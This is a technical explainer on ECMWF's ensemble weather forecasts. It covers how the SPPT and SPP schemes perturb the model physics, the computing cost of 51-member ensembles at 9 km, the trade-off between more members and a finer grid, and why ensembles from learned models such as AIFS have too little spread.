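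Its long-term aim is to drop re-centring and singular vectors and start the forecasts directly from the EDA. The EDA would then need the latest observations, an accuracy close to that of the unperturbed analysis, and enough spread of its own. Hólm, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Re-Centred Ensemble of Data Assimilations*, estimated that refining the EDA's grid to 9 km would close 40% of the gap in reliability. They expected the other 60% to come from better treatment of observation errors and model uncertainty.

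When Hólm and colleagues increased the observation errors and their perturbations by 40%, the initial spread matched that of the ensemble with singular vectors but then decayed during the forecast. One possible reason is that neighbouring observations share errors. The average of 100 independent errors is typically about a tenth the size of a single error, but if each pair has a correlation of 0.2, the average is about half the size. Independent perturbations therefore largely cancel over a region where the real errors do not. Leutbecher and Palmer cite correlations of that size between satellite wind measurements 200 to 300 km apart. Hólm and colleagues suggest that perturbing neighbouring observations together may help the spread to last.

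## How the physics is perturbed

An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting states has too little spread, even if those states sample the analysis error perfectly. The forecast model also has faults, and every member shares them. Suppose that by day 3 uncertainty in the starting state causes a typical temperature error of 1 degree, and the model's faults add an independent error of typically 0.75 degrees. The members scatter by only 1 degree, but the forecast error is typically √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 degrees, so the spread is 20% too small.

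*Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2017) defines model error as the error that would remain if the forecast started from exactly the true state. Model error grows in the same way as initial error. In a ten-day forecast, for example, any model error on the first day is an initial error for the other nine, because those days start from the model's own one-day forecast.

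ECMWF therefore also changes the physics at random, differently in each member. It used the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisation Tendencies scheme (SPPT) from October 1998 to November 2024 and has used the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisations scheme (SPP) since then.

### SPPT: one random factor for all the physics

Each parametrisation calculates how fast its process is changing the temperature, humidity and wind in a grid box. Such a rate of change is called a tendency. SPPT adds up the tendencies from the parametrisations and multiplies the total by a random factor:

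$$p = (1+\mu r)\,p_D$$

Here $p_D$ is the unperturbed total, $r$ is a random number with mean zero, and $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on height. If the physics would have warmed the air by 2 K a day, and $\mu$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.3, the member warms it by 2.6 K a day. The same $r$ applies to temperature, humidity and wind, and at every height in the column. ECMWF cuts off values of $r$ beyond ±1, so SPPT can switch the physics off or double it but cannot reverse it.

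The random number has to vary smoothly in space and time. Lock (2023), in *Representing model uncertainty*, compares three versions on 11 start dates. Using separate random numbers for every grid box and time step brought little benefit, and keeping the perturbations fixed throughout the forecast increased the errors. Christensen, in *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations*, explains that separate numbers bring little benefit because the model's equations quickly damp noise at the scale of the grid.

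To get a smooth field, ECMWF builds $r$ from waves on the sphere and updates the coefficient $\hat r$ of each wave at every time step:

$$\hat r(t+\Delta t) = \phi\,\hat r(t) + \rho\,\eta(t), \qquad \phi = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

The first term keeps most of the old pattern, and the second adds a new random number $\eta$. The time $\tau$ controls how long the pattern lasts. The factor $\rho$ is smaller for shorter waves, which makes the field smooth over a chosen distance. In its last years SPPT used the sum of three such patterns:

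| Distance scale | Time scale $\tau$ | Standard deviation | Correlation with the same pattern a day earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 6 hours | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 km | 3 days | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 km | 30 days | 0.048 | 0.97 |

Together the patterns have a standard deviation of 0.45, so the factor $1+r$ lies between about 0.55 and 1.45 two thirds of the time. The smallest pattern has the most effect in the first days of a forecast, and ECMWF included the largest mainly for forecasts of several weeks or months.

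The 1998 version drew separate random numbers for temperature, humidity and wind. In 2009 ECMWF switched to one shared pattern, which improved the forecasts by making very heavy rain less frequent in them. It adopted the three patterns in 2010, with larger standard deviations (0.52, 0.18 and 0.06) than those in the table.

SPPT improved the ensemble in tests by Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, who ran 46 forecasts of 20 members each from the same perturbed starting states, with and without model perturbations. For the west–east wind at 200 hPa, the model perturbations increased the spread by more than 20% in the tropics and by less than 10% elsewhere. They lowered the CRPS by about 10% in the tropics and by up to 2% elsewhere. SPPT accounted for nearly all of both effects. A second scheme, which represented energy passing from unresolved motions back to resolved ones, added almost nothing.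 SPPT took less than 2% of the model's run time.

### What one factor cannot represent

Suppose convection warms a layer of air by 5 K a day while evaporating cloud cools it by 5 K a day. SPPT multiplies the total tendency by a random factor. Here the total is zero, so the layer stays unperturbed in all 50 members, although both processes are uncertain. If convection had acted alone, the typical perturbation would have been 0.45 × 5 ≈ 2.2 K a day.

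The example is simplified, but the pair is real. Christensen, Lock and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing Independent Patterns into the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisation Tendencies (SPPT) scheme*, point out that ECMWF's convection scheme calculates the warming from moist convection, while its cloud scheme calculates the cooling as the cloud that convection leaves behind evaporates. If $p_i$ is the tendency from process $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $r$, the variance of the perturbed total under SPPT is

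$$\sigma^2\Big(\sum_i p_i\Big)^2$$

With an independent random factor for each process, it is

$$\sum_i \sigma^2 p_i^2$$

For the two processes above, the first formula gives a standard deviation of 0 and the second gives 3.1 K a day.

Using a single factor keeps the processes in proportion. ECMWF develops and tunes its parametrisations together, and errors in one may offset errors in another. Independent factors can break this balance. For example, a member might weaken convection, so that less water vapour rises, while strengthening the cloud scheme, so that more high cloud forms from that vapour. Even so, when Christensen and her colleagues tested independent factors, the ensemble became significantly more reliable in the tropics, mainly because its spread grew in regions of active convection.

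SPPT could also perturb the air too much where there was little uncertainty. In a clear sky by day, heating by sunlight roughly balances cooling by thermal radiation, so the total tendency is small. At night only the cooling remains, and SPPT perturbed it substantially, although clear-sky radiation is one of the best-understood parts of the model and is as certain by night as by day. In 2018 ECMWF removed clear-sky radiation from the total that SPPT multiplies.

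The formula has other faults. Because $r$ is the same at every height, SPPT can make convective heating stronger or weaker but cannot move it from the middle of the troposphere to the top. ECMWF also had to reduce $\mu$ to zero near the ground, where perturbing the large wind tendencies caused trouble, so members differed too little there.

SPPT also failed to conserve water and energy, because it changed the tendencies in the air but not the matching fluxes at the surface. If the parametrisations turn enough vapour into rain to give 10 mm a day, and $r$ is 0.4, the air loses 14 mm of water but the ground still receives 10 mm, so 4 mm disappears. Where $r$ is negative, the model creates water, but the gains and losses did not cancel. In ten-year runs of the climate model EC-Earth, SPPT dried the atmosphere, and the global excess of evaporation over precipitation grew from 0.016 to 0.16 mm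 a day. The net energy flux at the surface changed by 3.2 W/m², about as much as the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air.

In November 2016 ECMWF introduced a correction that made the global total of the perturbed tendencies equal the unperturbed total. This balanced the budget for the planet as a whole but not at each location. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Stochastic representation of model uncertainties at ECMWF* that the correction in effect moves water and energy through the atmosphere in a way that no physical process does.

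### SPP: random changes inside each parametrisation

SPP varies uncertain quantities inside the parametrisations instead of perturbing the total tendency. The parametrisations then calculate their tendencies as usual. The operational version has 27 perturbed elements, spread over convection, large-scale cloud, radiation, exchanges with the surface, turbulent mixing and the drag of waves over mountains. They include the entrainment rate (how quickly a convective cloud mixes in the air around it), the rate at which cloud water turns into rain, the relative humidity at which cloud starts to form, and the size of cloud droplets. The scientists who develop the parametrisations chose quantities that are poorly known and noticeably affect the forecast.

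Each element has its own probability distribution, anchored to the standard value that the unperturbed model uses. For most elements in the original version, the perturbed value $\xi$ is

$$\xi = \hat\xi\,e^{\Psi}, \qquad \Psi \sim N(\mu_\Psi,\sigma_\Psi^2)$$

where $\hat\xi$ is the standard value and $\Psi$ is a normally distributed random number. With $\mu_\Psi = 0$, the standard value is the median, so half of the perturbed values are above it. With $\mu_\Psi = -\sigma_\Psi^2/2$, it is the mean. The exponential is always positive, so a rate can never change sign. For the entrainment rate $\sigma_\Psi$ was 0.3, which puts about four fifths of the values between two thirds and one and a half times the standard. The transport of momentum by convection has a normal distribution instead, because organised storms sometimes carry momentum in the opposite direction to the usual one.

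Every element also has its own random field, independent of the other 26. Each field is the sum of two patterns, one with scales of 1,000 km and 3 days and the other with scales of 3,000 km and 30 days. A member may therefore have a high entrainment rate over the western Pacific for several days while its cloud droplets there are close to their standard size.

The layer with 5 K of heating and 5 K of cooling shows the difference from SPPT. The SPP values in this table are invented to show the mechanism, since the real response depends on the state of the air:

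| Temperature change in K a day | Convection | Evaporating cloud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed model | +5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| SPPT, $r = 0.4$ | +7.0 | −7.0 | 0 |
| SPP, lower entrainment rate | +6.0 | −5.5 | +0.5 |
| SPP, faster evaporation of cloud | +5.0 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

In the third row, convection is stronger because the clouds mix in less dry air. The stronger convection leaves more cloud behind, so the cooling also increases, though by less. The model runs its parametrisations in sequence and passes on the results, so the cloud scheme responds to the altered convection. SPP therefore allows the two processes to differ in strength while keeping them linked, whereas independent factors would break the link.

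The budgets also close with SPP, because the model calculates the rain reaching the ground from the same perturbed quantities as the drying of the air. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues checked this in forecasts on a 25 km grid in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP in the IFS*. With SPP, the unexplained remainder in the water budget was about as small as in the unperturbed forecast. With SPPT, it was at least ten times larger on average, and in places nearly as large as the precipitation itself. SPP's perturbations also don't need to be reduced near the ground, and they can change the shape of a heating profile as well as its strength.

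### Tests of SPP against SPPT

The first version of SPP had sounder physics than SPPT but less skill. Ollinaho, Lock and colleagues (2016), in *Towards process-level representation of model uncertainties*, perturbed 20 quantities, all with the same pattern scale of 2,000 km and 3 days. They compared 21-member ensembles on a grid of about 50 km, started on 46 dates between December 2013 and November 2014. Compared with perturbing only the starting states, SPPT lowered the day-5 CRPS for the west–east wind at 850 hPa in the tropics by 9%, and SPP lowered it by 6%. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, both lowered it by about 2%. SPP was better for temperature 2 m above the ground in the first couple of days, as expected of a scheme that works near the surface. SPP increased the run time by 5.7% and SPPT by 1.8%.

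The comparison slightly favoured SPPT, since ECMWF had tuned the starting perturbations for an ensemble that used it. Ollinaho and colleagues also found that smaller, faster-changing patterns, with scales of 500 km and 6 hours, produced less spread. Values that stayed the same across the globe and throughout the forecast gave the largest error in the ensemble mean, possibly because changing one quantity everywhere for two weeks upsets its balance with the others.

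The 2016 result left open whether SPP was inherently weaker or only badly configured. In *Revision of the Stochastically Perturbed Parametrisations model uncertainty scheme* (2021), Lang, Lock and colleagues increased the number of perturbed quantities to 27 and changed many of the distributions. They also shortened the distance scale to 1,000 km, because the longer one had produced too much spread at large scales. They tested the new version with eight members on a 29 km grid from 212 start dates in one summer and one winter. Its skill, measured by the fair CRPS, was comparable to SPPT's, so the configuration had been the problem.

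The last comparison before the switch used the operational 9 km grid, with eight members and 282 start dates in the winter of 2021/22 and the summer of 2022. SPP improved most scores outside the tropics. In the tropics, temperature forecasts at 500 and 250 hPa improved by about 10%, while wind forecasts at some levels became 1 to 2% worse. Near-surface forecasts of temperature and wind improved. The spread of 10 m wind rose by about 25% at 48 hours, while the spread higher up fell by 1 to 2% outside the tropics.

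SPP also produces more tropical cyclones, mostly because it changes the momentum that convection carries. ECMWF's staff disagree about whether this is good for weaker storms. Leutbecher and colleagues find that the increase seems to bring forecasts closer to the observed frequency of storms with winds above 20 m/s, and they suspect that observations miss some of the weaker storms. Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues, in *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*, think the model already had too many weak storms and that SPP probably makes this worse, but they expect it to help with deep storms, which are still too rare in the forecasts.

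ECMWF introduced SPP on 12 November 2024, in Cycle 49r1. In northern winter, the CRPS for 10 m wind improved by 12% at day 1 and 6% at day 10, mainly because of SPP, a better calculation of the 10 m wind and changes to the land surface. In Cycle 50r1, ECMWF modified SPP to reduce the extra wind spread.

### The objection that the amplitudes are tuned

ECMWF based the 27 distributions on experts' estimates of how uncertain each quantity was, not on measurements of model error. The developers then adjusted the distributions over several rounds of forecasts to obtain "the right level of variance". ECMWF's distance and time scales for SPPT were also, according to Christensen, "simply tuned to give the best results". In some learned models, this tuning happens during training, which adjusts the effect of random noise to minimise a probabilistic score.

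If ECMWF adjusts the perturbations until the spread matches the error, the match is not evidence that they resemble the model's real errors, because they may be compensating for something else. For example, if the starting state accounts for 3 units of the error variance at day 5 and the model for 1, an ensemble that gets 2 units from each has the right total spread, but both parts are wrong. This could happen at ECMWF because it also tunes the singular vectors to get enough spread. When it refined the EDA's grid and introduced SPP in 2024, the EDA's spread rose by 15 to 20% outside the tropics, and ECMWF made the singular-vector perturbations 15% smaller.

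ECMWF addresses this by using the same scheme for all its forecasts, from the few hours of a data assimilation cycle to seasonal forecasts of several months. In the example, the starting perturbations are too small, so the ensemble would have too little spread on day 1, before the model perturbations have had time to act. A wrong division between the two sources is therefore likely to show up at some lead time. This is a good safeguard against large mistakes, but it does not show that each of the 27 distributions is right, because many combinations could give similar spread.

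Ollinaho and colleagues found that larger perturbations gave more spread but usually also a larger error in the ensemble mean, which limits how large the perturbations can usefully be. A lower CRPS is weaker evidence for a scheme than it looks, because almost any reasonable extra spread will improve the score of an ensemble that has too little. But in the 2017 comparison, SPPT also reduced the error of the ensemble mean in the tropics by about 10%, which is harder to achieve by adding spread alone.

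Christensen estimated model error from nine days of a simulation of the tropical Indian Ocean and western Pacific. The simulation's 4 km grid was fine enough to produce most of its rain without a convection parametrisation. She averaged the simulation over boxes of about 30 km and used the averages to drive a version of ECMWF's model that calculates one column of air at a time. The difference between the model's tendencies and the simulation's is an estimate of the error that a random scheme should represent.

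The measured errors grew with the size of the tendency, which supports multiplying by a random factor. They also showed some persistence in space and time. But they did not support using one factor for all heights, variables and processes, which favours SPP's separate treatment of each process. They were also skewed, with occasional large positive errors that SPPT's symmetrical distribution cannot produce. The evidence covers only nine days in one tropical region, and the errors were measured against a UK Met Office model that does not fully resolve convection. The evidence also concerns tendencies, so it does not give widths for SPP's 27 distributions.

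One reason to expect some compensation is that SPP covers only the parametrisations. The model also makes errors in solving the equations of motion, and if ECMWF tunes SPP to supply the whole of the missing spread, SPP has to stand in for these too. Lock describes a scheme under development for one such error. To move air with the wind, the model works out where the air now in each grid box was one time step earlier, and refines its estimate in several rounds. The estimates settle slowly where the wind changes sharply, for example around a typhoon. If $D_i$ is the estimate after round $i$, the scheme uses

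$$D^{*} = D_i + r\,(D_i - D_{i-1})$$

with a random $r$, so the perturbation is large only where the estimates still disagree. In an early test on Typhoon Neoguri of July 2014, with 20 perturbed members and no other perturbations, the largest spread developed at the storm and moved with it.

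## Why a physics-based ensemble is expensive

A physics-based ensemble is expensive because the full model has to run 51 times on a fine grid within a few hours of the starting time. Random changes to the physics add only a few percent to the computing time.

### One member, one run and one day

Each member is a 15-day forecast on a grid with about 9 km spacing and 137 vertical levels. The grid has about 6.6 million columns and therefore about 900 million boxes. The model advances 7.5 minutes at a time, so each member takes 2,880 steps and about 2.6 trillion box updates.

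Alexe, Lang and colleagues report in *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* that one member takes about an hour on 96 processors with 64 cores each, not counting input and output. A run of 51 members therefore takes 4,896 processor-hours, or 204 days on a single processor. The ensemble runs four times a day, forecasting 15 days ahead from 00 and 12 UTC and six days ahead from 06 and 18 UTC, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*. At the same speed, the two 15-day runs need about 9,800 processor-hours a day and the two six-day runs about 3,900.

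The one-hour figure is for Cycle 48r1, which ECMWF introduced in 2023. It should still be roughly right, because Cycle 50r1 has the same grid and levels (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*). The change from SPPT to SPP has probably made each member a few percent slower to run.

*Scaling IFS to 1 km and beyond* (Hadade, 2025) gives newer measurements from two European supercomputers. On 64 nodes (the individual computers within a supercomputer), the 9 km model simulated 416 days per megawatt-hour on one machine and 738 on the other. At those rates, a 15-day member would use 36 or 20 kWh, and 51 members would use 1.8 or 1.0 MWh. These figures appear to cover only the atmosphere, so the ocean, waves and output would use more energy.

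### The delivery deadline

According to ECMWF, its supercomputer in Bologna has four clusters of 1,920 nodes each for large parallel jobs, with two processors in each node. Together they provide 368,640 processor-hours a day. The four ensemble runs use less than 4% of those hours, but they need their share all at once.

According to ECMWF's *Atmospheric model Ensemble 15-day forecast*, users receive the start of the 00 UTC forecast at 06:40 and day 15 at 07:40. That is four minutes per forecast day, which matches the pace of a member that takes an hour to run. The members have to run at the same time, because running them one after another on 96 processors would take more than two days. Users in energy, agriculture, food distribution and road maintenance make decisions early in the morning, as a Météo-France director explains in ECMWF's *Ensemble forecasts disseminated 40 minutes earlier*.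 If the forecast arrives too late, they have to use the previous day's 12 UTC forecast.

Running all 51 members at the same time takes 2,448 nodes. ECMWF runs urgent work on only two of its four clusters, keeping a third for testing upgrades and a fourth in reserve. It counts on 85% of the nodes in those two clusters, or 3,264, so the ensemble uses three quarters of those nodes for an hour. Doubling the number of members would take 4,896 nodes, more than the two clusters have, so ECMWF would have to deliver the forecast later or buy a bigger machine.

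An ensemble could finish sooner if each member ran on more nodes, but it would use more energy because the nodes would spend a larger share of their time exchanging data. In Hadade's measurements, going from 64 to 256 nodes raised the energy used for the same 9 km forecast by 25% on one machine and nearly doubled it on the other.

### Where the time goes

Hadade also gives the share of each part of the code in the cost of the 9 km ensemble:

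| Part of the code | What it does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrisations | Estimate clouds, convection, radiation, turbulence and other unresolved processes | 27.9% |
| Grid-point dynamics | Move heat, moisture and momentum with the wind | 20.9% |
| Input and output | Mainly write the results to disk | 14.9% |
| Spectral transforms | Convert fields from grid values to waves and back | 14.0% |
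| Wave model | Forecasts ocean waves | 8.4% |
| Ocean model | Forecasts currents, temperature and sea ice | 4.5% |
| Semi-implicit solver | Keeps the fastest atmospheric waves stable | 1.4% |
| Other | | 8.0% |

No single part of the model dominates the run time, so speeding up any one part helps only moderately. If the parametrisations ran twice as fast, a member would still take 86% of its current run time.

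The parts of the model differ in how easily they can be divided among many processors. A parametrisation works on one column of air at a time and needs no data from the others. Calculating how the wind moves air requires values from nearby columns, which may be on another node. The spectral transforms are the hardest to divide because each wave extends around the globe and its amplitude depends on values everywhere, so every time step requires a large exchange of data across all the nodes. But the transforms let the model solve for the fastest atmospheric waves with little computation, which allows a much longer time step than it could otherwise use.

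On a finer grid with more nodes, this exchange comes to take most of the run time. Hadade's runs at about 1.4 km spent 34% of their time on the transforms with 400 nodes of one machine, and 77% with 1,980 nodes. Adding ensemble members does not increase this share, because the members exchange no data with one another.

The ocean and waves used to take a larger share of the ensemble's computing. Hatfield, Mogensen and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-precision ocean modelling at ECMWF*, put it at 37% at 18 km, compared with 13% in Hadade's figures for 9 km. One likely reason is that the atmosphere needs much more computing on the finer grid.

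### Why half the grid spacing costs eight times as much

Halving the grid spacing puts two boxes in place of one in each horizontal direction, so the model has four times as many columns. The time step also has to shrink by about half, because air crosses a smaller box in less time and the model would otherwise lose accuracy. Four times the columns and twice the steps make eight times the work. If $\Delta x$ is the grid spacing and $L$ the number of levels, then

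$$\text{cost} \propto \frac{L}{(\Delta x)^3}$$

ECMWF refined the ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km in June 2023 and reports that this increased the computation needed by a factor of eight.

Hadade tested the fourfold part of this rule by giving each finer grid four times as many nodes. If the work per step rises exactly fourfold, the time per step should stay the same. From 18 to 9 km, the time per step rose from 0.48 to 0.52 seconds on one machine and from 0.56 to 0.64 seconds on the other. With twice as many steps, the total cost would rise by a factor of about 9, so the rule slightly understates the increase.

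A physics-based ensemble uses much more energy at finer grids. Going from 9 to 1.4 km should multiply the computation by (9/1.4)³, or about 270. In Hadade's measurements, the energy per simulated day rose 330-fold on one machine and 390-fold on the other, although the 1.4 km runs also included an ocean model. A 15-day member at 1.4 km would use 8 to 12 MWh, and a 51-member ensemble would use 410 to 610 MWh. ECMWF's data centre has 10 MW of power available, so a single ensemble run would use all of it for about two days.

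In *Focus on ensembles*, ECMWF's Director-General, Rabier, writes that from 1992 until 2023 the centre ran its ensembles on a coarser grid than its single forecast because ensembles need more computing power.

### Assimilation, data and forecasts of the past

The EDA, whose 51 runs supply the starting states, runs twice a day and also uses the 9 km grid. Running the model once through the 12-hour assimilation window takes only a thirtieth of the computing time of a 15-day forecast, but each analysis also needs many runs of the tangent-linear model and its adjoint on a coarser grid. The EDA runs when processors are free, so it adds to the total computing load but not to the morning peak.

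Each 00 or 12 UTC cycle writes about 80 TB to ECMWF's database of forecast fields, and about 27 TB of products go out to users. The move to 9 km grid spacing multiplied the amount of data written by 2.5. Storage and network capacity therefore have to grow with the forecast's output. The figure of one hour per member does not include storage or network use.

Re-forecasts, which ECMWF makes for past dates with the current model, add much more computing. They show what the model normally predicts for a place and time of year. Because every model has biases, forecasters compare each new forecast with this model climate to judge how extreme it is. If the model is usually 2 °C too cold in a valley in January, a forecast of −5 °C there is less unusual than it looks.

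*Introduction to Cycle 49r1* (Pidduck and Dando, 2024) describes the present arrangement for the 15-day ensemble. Every fourth day from the 1st to the 29th of each month, ECMWF runs 11 members for the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years, or 220 members per date. The model climate for a given day combines nine such dates, which gives 9 × 20 × 11 = 1,980 values for each place and lead time.

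There are 95 of these dates in a year because ECMWF skips 29 February, so the re-forecasts come to 20,900 members a year, or 57 a day. The two daily 15-day runs have 102 members in total, so the re-forecasts add more than half to the computation those runs need.

ECMWF also runs a separate sub-seasonal ensemble every day, with 101 members that go 46 days ahead on a 36 km grid. Its re-forecasts, as ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* sets out, have 11 members for each of 20 years and start every two days. By the rule of eight, a day of forecast at 36 km costs 1/64 as much as a day at 9 km. The table converts all of these runs into the equivalent number of 15-day members at 9 km:

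| Forecasts | Equivalent 15-day members per day |
|---|---|
| 15-day ensemble, two runs | 102 |
| Six-day ensemble, two runs | 41 |
| Re-forecasts for the 15-day ensemble | 57 |
| Sub-seasonal ensemble | 5 |
| Re-forecasts for the sub-seasonal ensemble | 5 |
| Total | 210 |

At 96 processor-hours each, these members take about 20,000 processor-hours a day, or 5 to 6% of the machine's capacity. That excludes the EDA, the output and ECMWF's other assimilation runs. ECMWF sets aside 25% of the capacity for all its urgent work and for testing new versions before they go live.

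### More members or a finer grid

A centre with more computer time can run more members or use a finer grid. The benefit of more members follows from the CRPS formula given earlier. In a reliable ensemble, the observation behaves like one more member, so the average distance from a member to the observation equals the average distance between two different members. Call this distance $\Delta$. The first term of the CRPS then averages $\Delta$. In the double sum, $M(M-1)$ of the $M^2$ pairs consist of different members, so the second term averages $\Delta(M-1)/2M$. The expected score is

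$$\Delta - \frac{M-1}{2M}\,\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(1+\frac1M\right)$$

An unlimited ensemble would score $\Delta/2$, so an ensemble of $M$ members scores worse by a factor of $1+1/M$. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel had worked out how ensemble size affects this score in general in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*. Leutbecher's *How many ensemble members are desirable?* finds that the rule also holds reasonably well for upper-air variables outside the tropics in ECMWF's real ensemble, which is not perfectly reliable. The test used 200 members on a coarser grid for 92 forecasts in summer 2016 and is described in Leutbecher (2017), *Ensemble size*.

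The CRPS changes slowly with size, but other measures change faster. This table adds the typical sampling error when the true chance of an event is 30%, and the chance that no member shows an event whose true probability is 2%:

| Members | CRPS relative to an unlimited ensemble | Typical error in a 30% probability | Chance of missing a 2% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 14 points | 82% |
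| 50 | 1.02 | 6 points | 36% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 5 points | 13% |
| 400 | 1.0025 | 2 points | 0.03% |

Increasing an ensemble from 10 to 50 members lowers the CRPS by 7%, but going from 50 to 100 lowers it by only another 1%. The sampling error of a probability falls with the square root of the number of members, so halving the error takes four times as many members. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) reports the same square-root law for the ensemble mean of every variable studied, even with fewer than 10 members. Forecasts of rare events gain most from a larger ensemble, a point Leutbecher makes about users who should act even when the chance of bad weather is small, because protection costs little compared with the possible damage.

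In 2023 ECMWF refined its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km. With the computing power this took, it could have run 400 members at 18 km, which would have improved the CRPS by 1.7%. Even an unlimited number would have improved it by only 2%. *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, 2023) reports that with the 9 km grid most scores for temperature, wind and rain near the ground improved by 2 to 6%, and most scores higher up by 1 to 3%. Errors in the central pressure of tropical cyclones fell by about 20%. A coarse grid smooths out the steep pressure gradient around a cyclone's centre in every member, so adding members does not reduce these errors.

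This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the finer grid, because the same upgrade also changed the data assimilation and the treatment of snow. It also provides little evidence about rare events, for which 400 members might have been more useful. But for ordinary forecasts of surface weather up to 15 days ahead, the finer grid was probably the better choice.

For forecasts several weeks ahead, the evidence favours adding members over refining the grid. Vitart, Balmaseda and colleagues (2022), in *The next extended-range configuration for IFS Cycle 48r1*, report that grids as fine as 9 km brought no statistically significant gain in skill at that range, but that going from 51 to 101 members significantly improved the CRPS skill score at all lead times. The signal that far ahead is often small compared with the ensemble spread, and a small ensemble can't reliably detect a slight shift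 in the probabilities.

### Ways of saving

Until 2023, the sub-seasonal forecast was a continuation of the 15-day one, so its re-forecasts also had to start on the finer grid. Vitart and colleagues write that the first 15 days took most of the computing time for the re-forecasts. Separating the two ensembles let ECMWF use a 9 km grid for the 15-day forecast, where finer resolution helps, and more members for the sub-seasonal forecast, where a larger ensemble helps. Without the separation, today's re-forecasts would need 112 members a day at 9 km instead of 57, because the sub-seasonal re-forecasts start twice as often as the 15-day ones.

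Daily sub-seasonal runs also let users combine the latest forecast with those from previous days, which gives about 300 members from three runs without extra computation. The older members are less skilful, but the benefit of having more members outweighs this. Adding one earlier run works best for week 2, and adding up to three works best for week 4. Users can also merge the sub-seasonal ensemble with the 15-day one, since ECMWF perturbs them with different random numbers.

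ECMWF had already made a large saving in May 2021 by changing how the model stores numbers. Double precision uses 64 bits for each number and single precision uses 32. With shorter numbers, the processors calculate faster and move less data to and from memory. Balsamo, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Forecasting at ECMWF*, give the relative cost of four versions of the ensemble:

| Precision | 91 levels | 137 levels |
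|---|---|---|
| Double | 100% | 155.5% |
| Single | 57.9% | 87.5% |

Switching from double to single precision alone cut computing time by 42%. ECMWF used most of the saving to raise the number of vertical levels from 91 to 137, and the new ensemble still took 12.5% less computing time than the old one. If the ratio is the same on today's grid, a member that takes an hour in single precision would take about 1 hour 43 minutes in double precision.

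The accuracy lost by using single precision is small compared with the other errors in a forecast. A single-precision number can store a temperature near 288 K to within about 0.00003 degrees, whereas the analysis may be wrong by a large fraction of a degree. Rounding errors can still build up, so ECMWF kept double precision for the data assimilation and for a few sensitive calculations in the forecast, some of which run only once, at the start. Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues, in *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts*, compared the two precisions in 619 individual forecasts and found almost no difference in skill. Forecast tracks of Hurricane Laura in single and double precision differed by much less than the ensemble's spread. The extra vertical levels improved many ensemble scores by 0.5 to 2%, and temperature scores in the stratosphere by 5 to 20%.

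After the 2023 upgrade, ECMWF ran two nearly identical unperturbed forecasts, the ensemble's control and the former high-resolution forecast. Since Cycle 50r1 it has run only one, which saves about 2% of the computing needed for an ensemble run.

Research uses about half of the machine's time, the largest share, and running a full ensemble makes each experiment slow. The fair CRPS lets researchers test changes to the model with fewer members. Leutbecher found that fair scores from ensembles of 2 to 8 members can predict how a change will affect the CRPS of 50 members, as long as the members are interchangeable. The 282-date comparison of SPP and SPPT relied on this, using eight members and 2,256 forecasts for each scheme instead of the 14,100 needed for 50 members.

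## Perturbing a learned model from outside

A learned model makes a forecast far faster than a physics-based one, so the way to build a learned ensemble with the least computing is to run one network many times from slightly different starting states. *Pangu-Weather* (2022), which introduced one of the first learned models to beat physics-based forecasts, made an ensemble this way by adding noise to the starting state. Its network ran more than 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's model.

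The members of such an ensemble stay too close together. ECMWF tested this approach with the single-forecast version of AIFS, which it made operational as AIFS Single on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Clare, Adewoyin and colleagues (*AIFS*, 2024) ran 50 members from the perturbed starting states of IFS ENS. The spread was well below the error of the ensemble mean, a result they labelled "Overconfident!" on their slide.

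Part of the shortfall would appear with any model, because perturbing the starting states does not account for model uncertainty, and the single-forecast network has nothing like SPP to represent it. The rest comes from how developers train the network.

### Why squared-error training blurs a forecast

Developers train most single-forecast networks to minimise the squared difference between the forecast and the analysis. Suppose that a storm with a central pressure 40 hPa below its surroundings is equally likely to reach place A or place B. This table gives the squared error, added up over the two places, of three possible forecasts:

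| Forecast | If the storm reaches A | If the storm reaches B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storm at A (40 and 0 hPa) | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| No storm (0 and 0 hPa) | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Half a storm at each (20 and 20 hPa) | 800 | 800 | 800 |

A forecast that puts a full-strength storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the storm that doesn't exist and once for missing the real one. Forecasters call this the double penalty. If the storm is equally likely to occur in either of two places, forecasting it in one of them therefore scores no better on average than forecasting no storm. Forecasting a weak storm in both places scores best, although that outcome cannot happen.

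The same holds for any uncertain quantity $y$ and any single forecast $f$:

$$E\left[(y-f)^2\right] = \text{Var}(y) + \left(f-E[y]\right)^2$$

The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when $f$ equals the average of the possible outcomes. That average is a sensible choice for someone who wants one number, but an ensemble member should be a state the atmosphere could reach.

The smoothing gets stronger when training covers a longer forecast. Developers train AIFS Single on forecasts of up to 12 six-hour steps (72 hours) and add up the errors across the steps. The possible outcomes differ more after three days than after six hours, so their average loses more detail. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which single-forecast learned models put weather systems in the right places but made them too smooth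 and underestimated extreme wind and rain.

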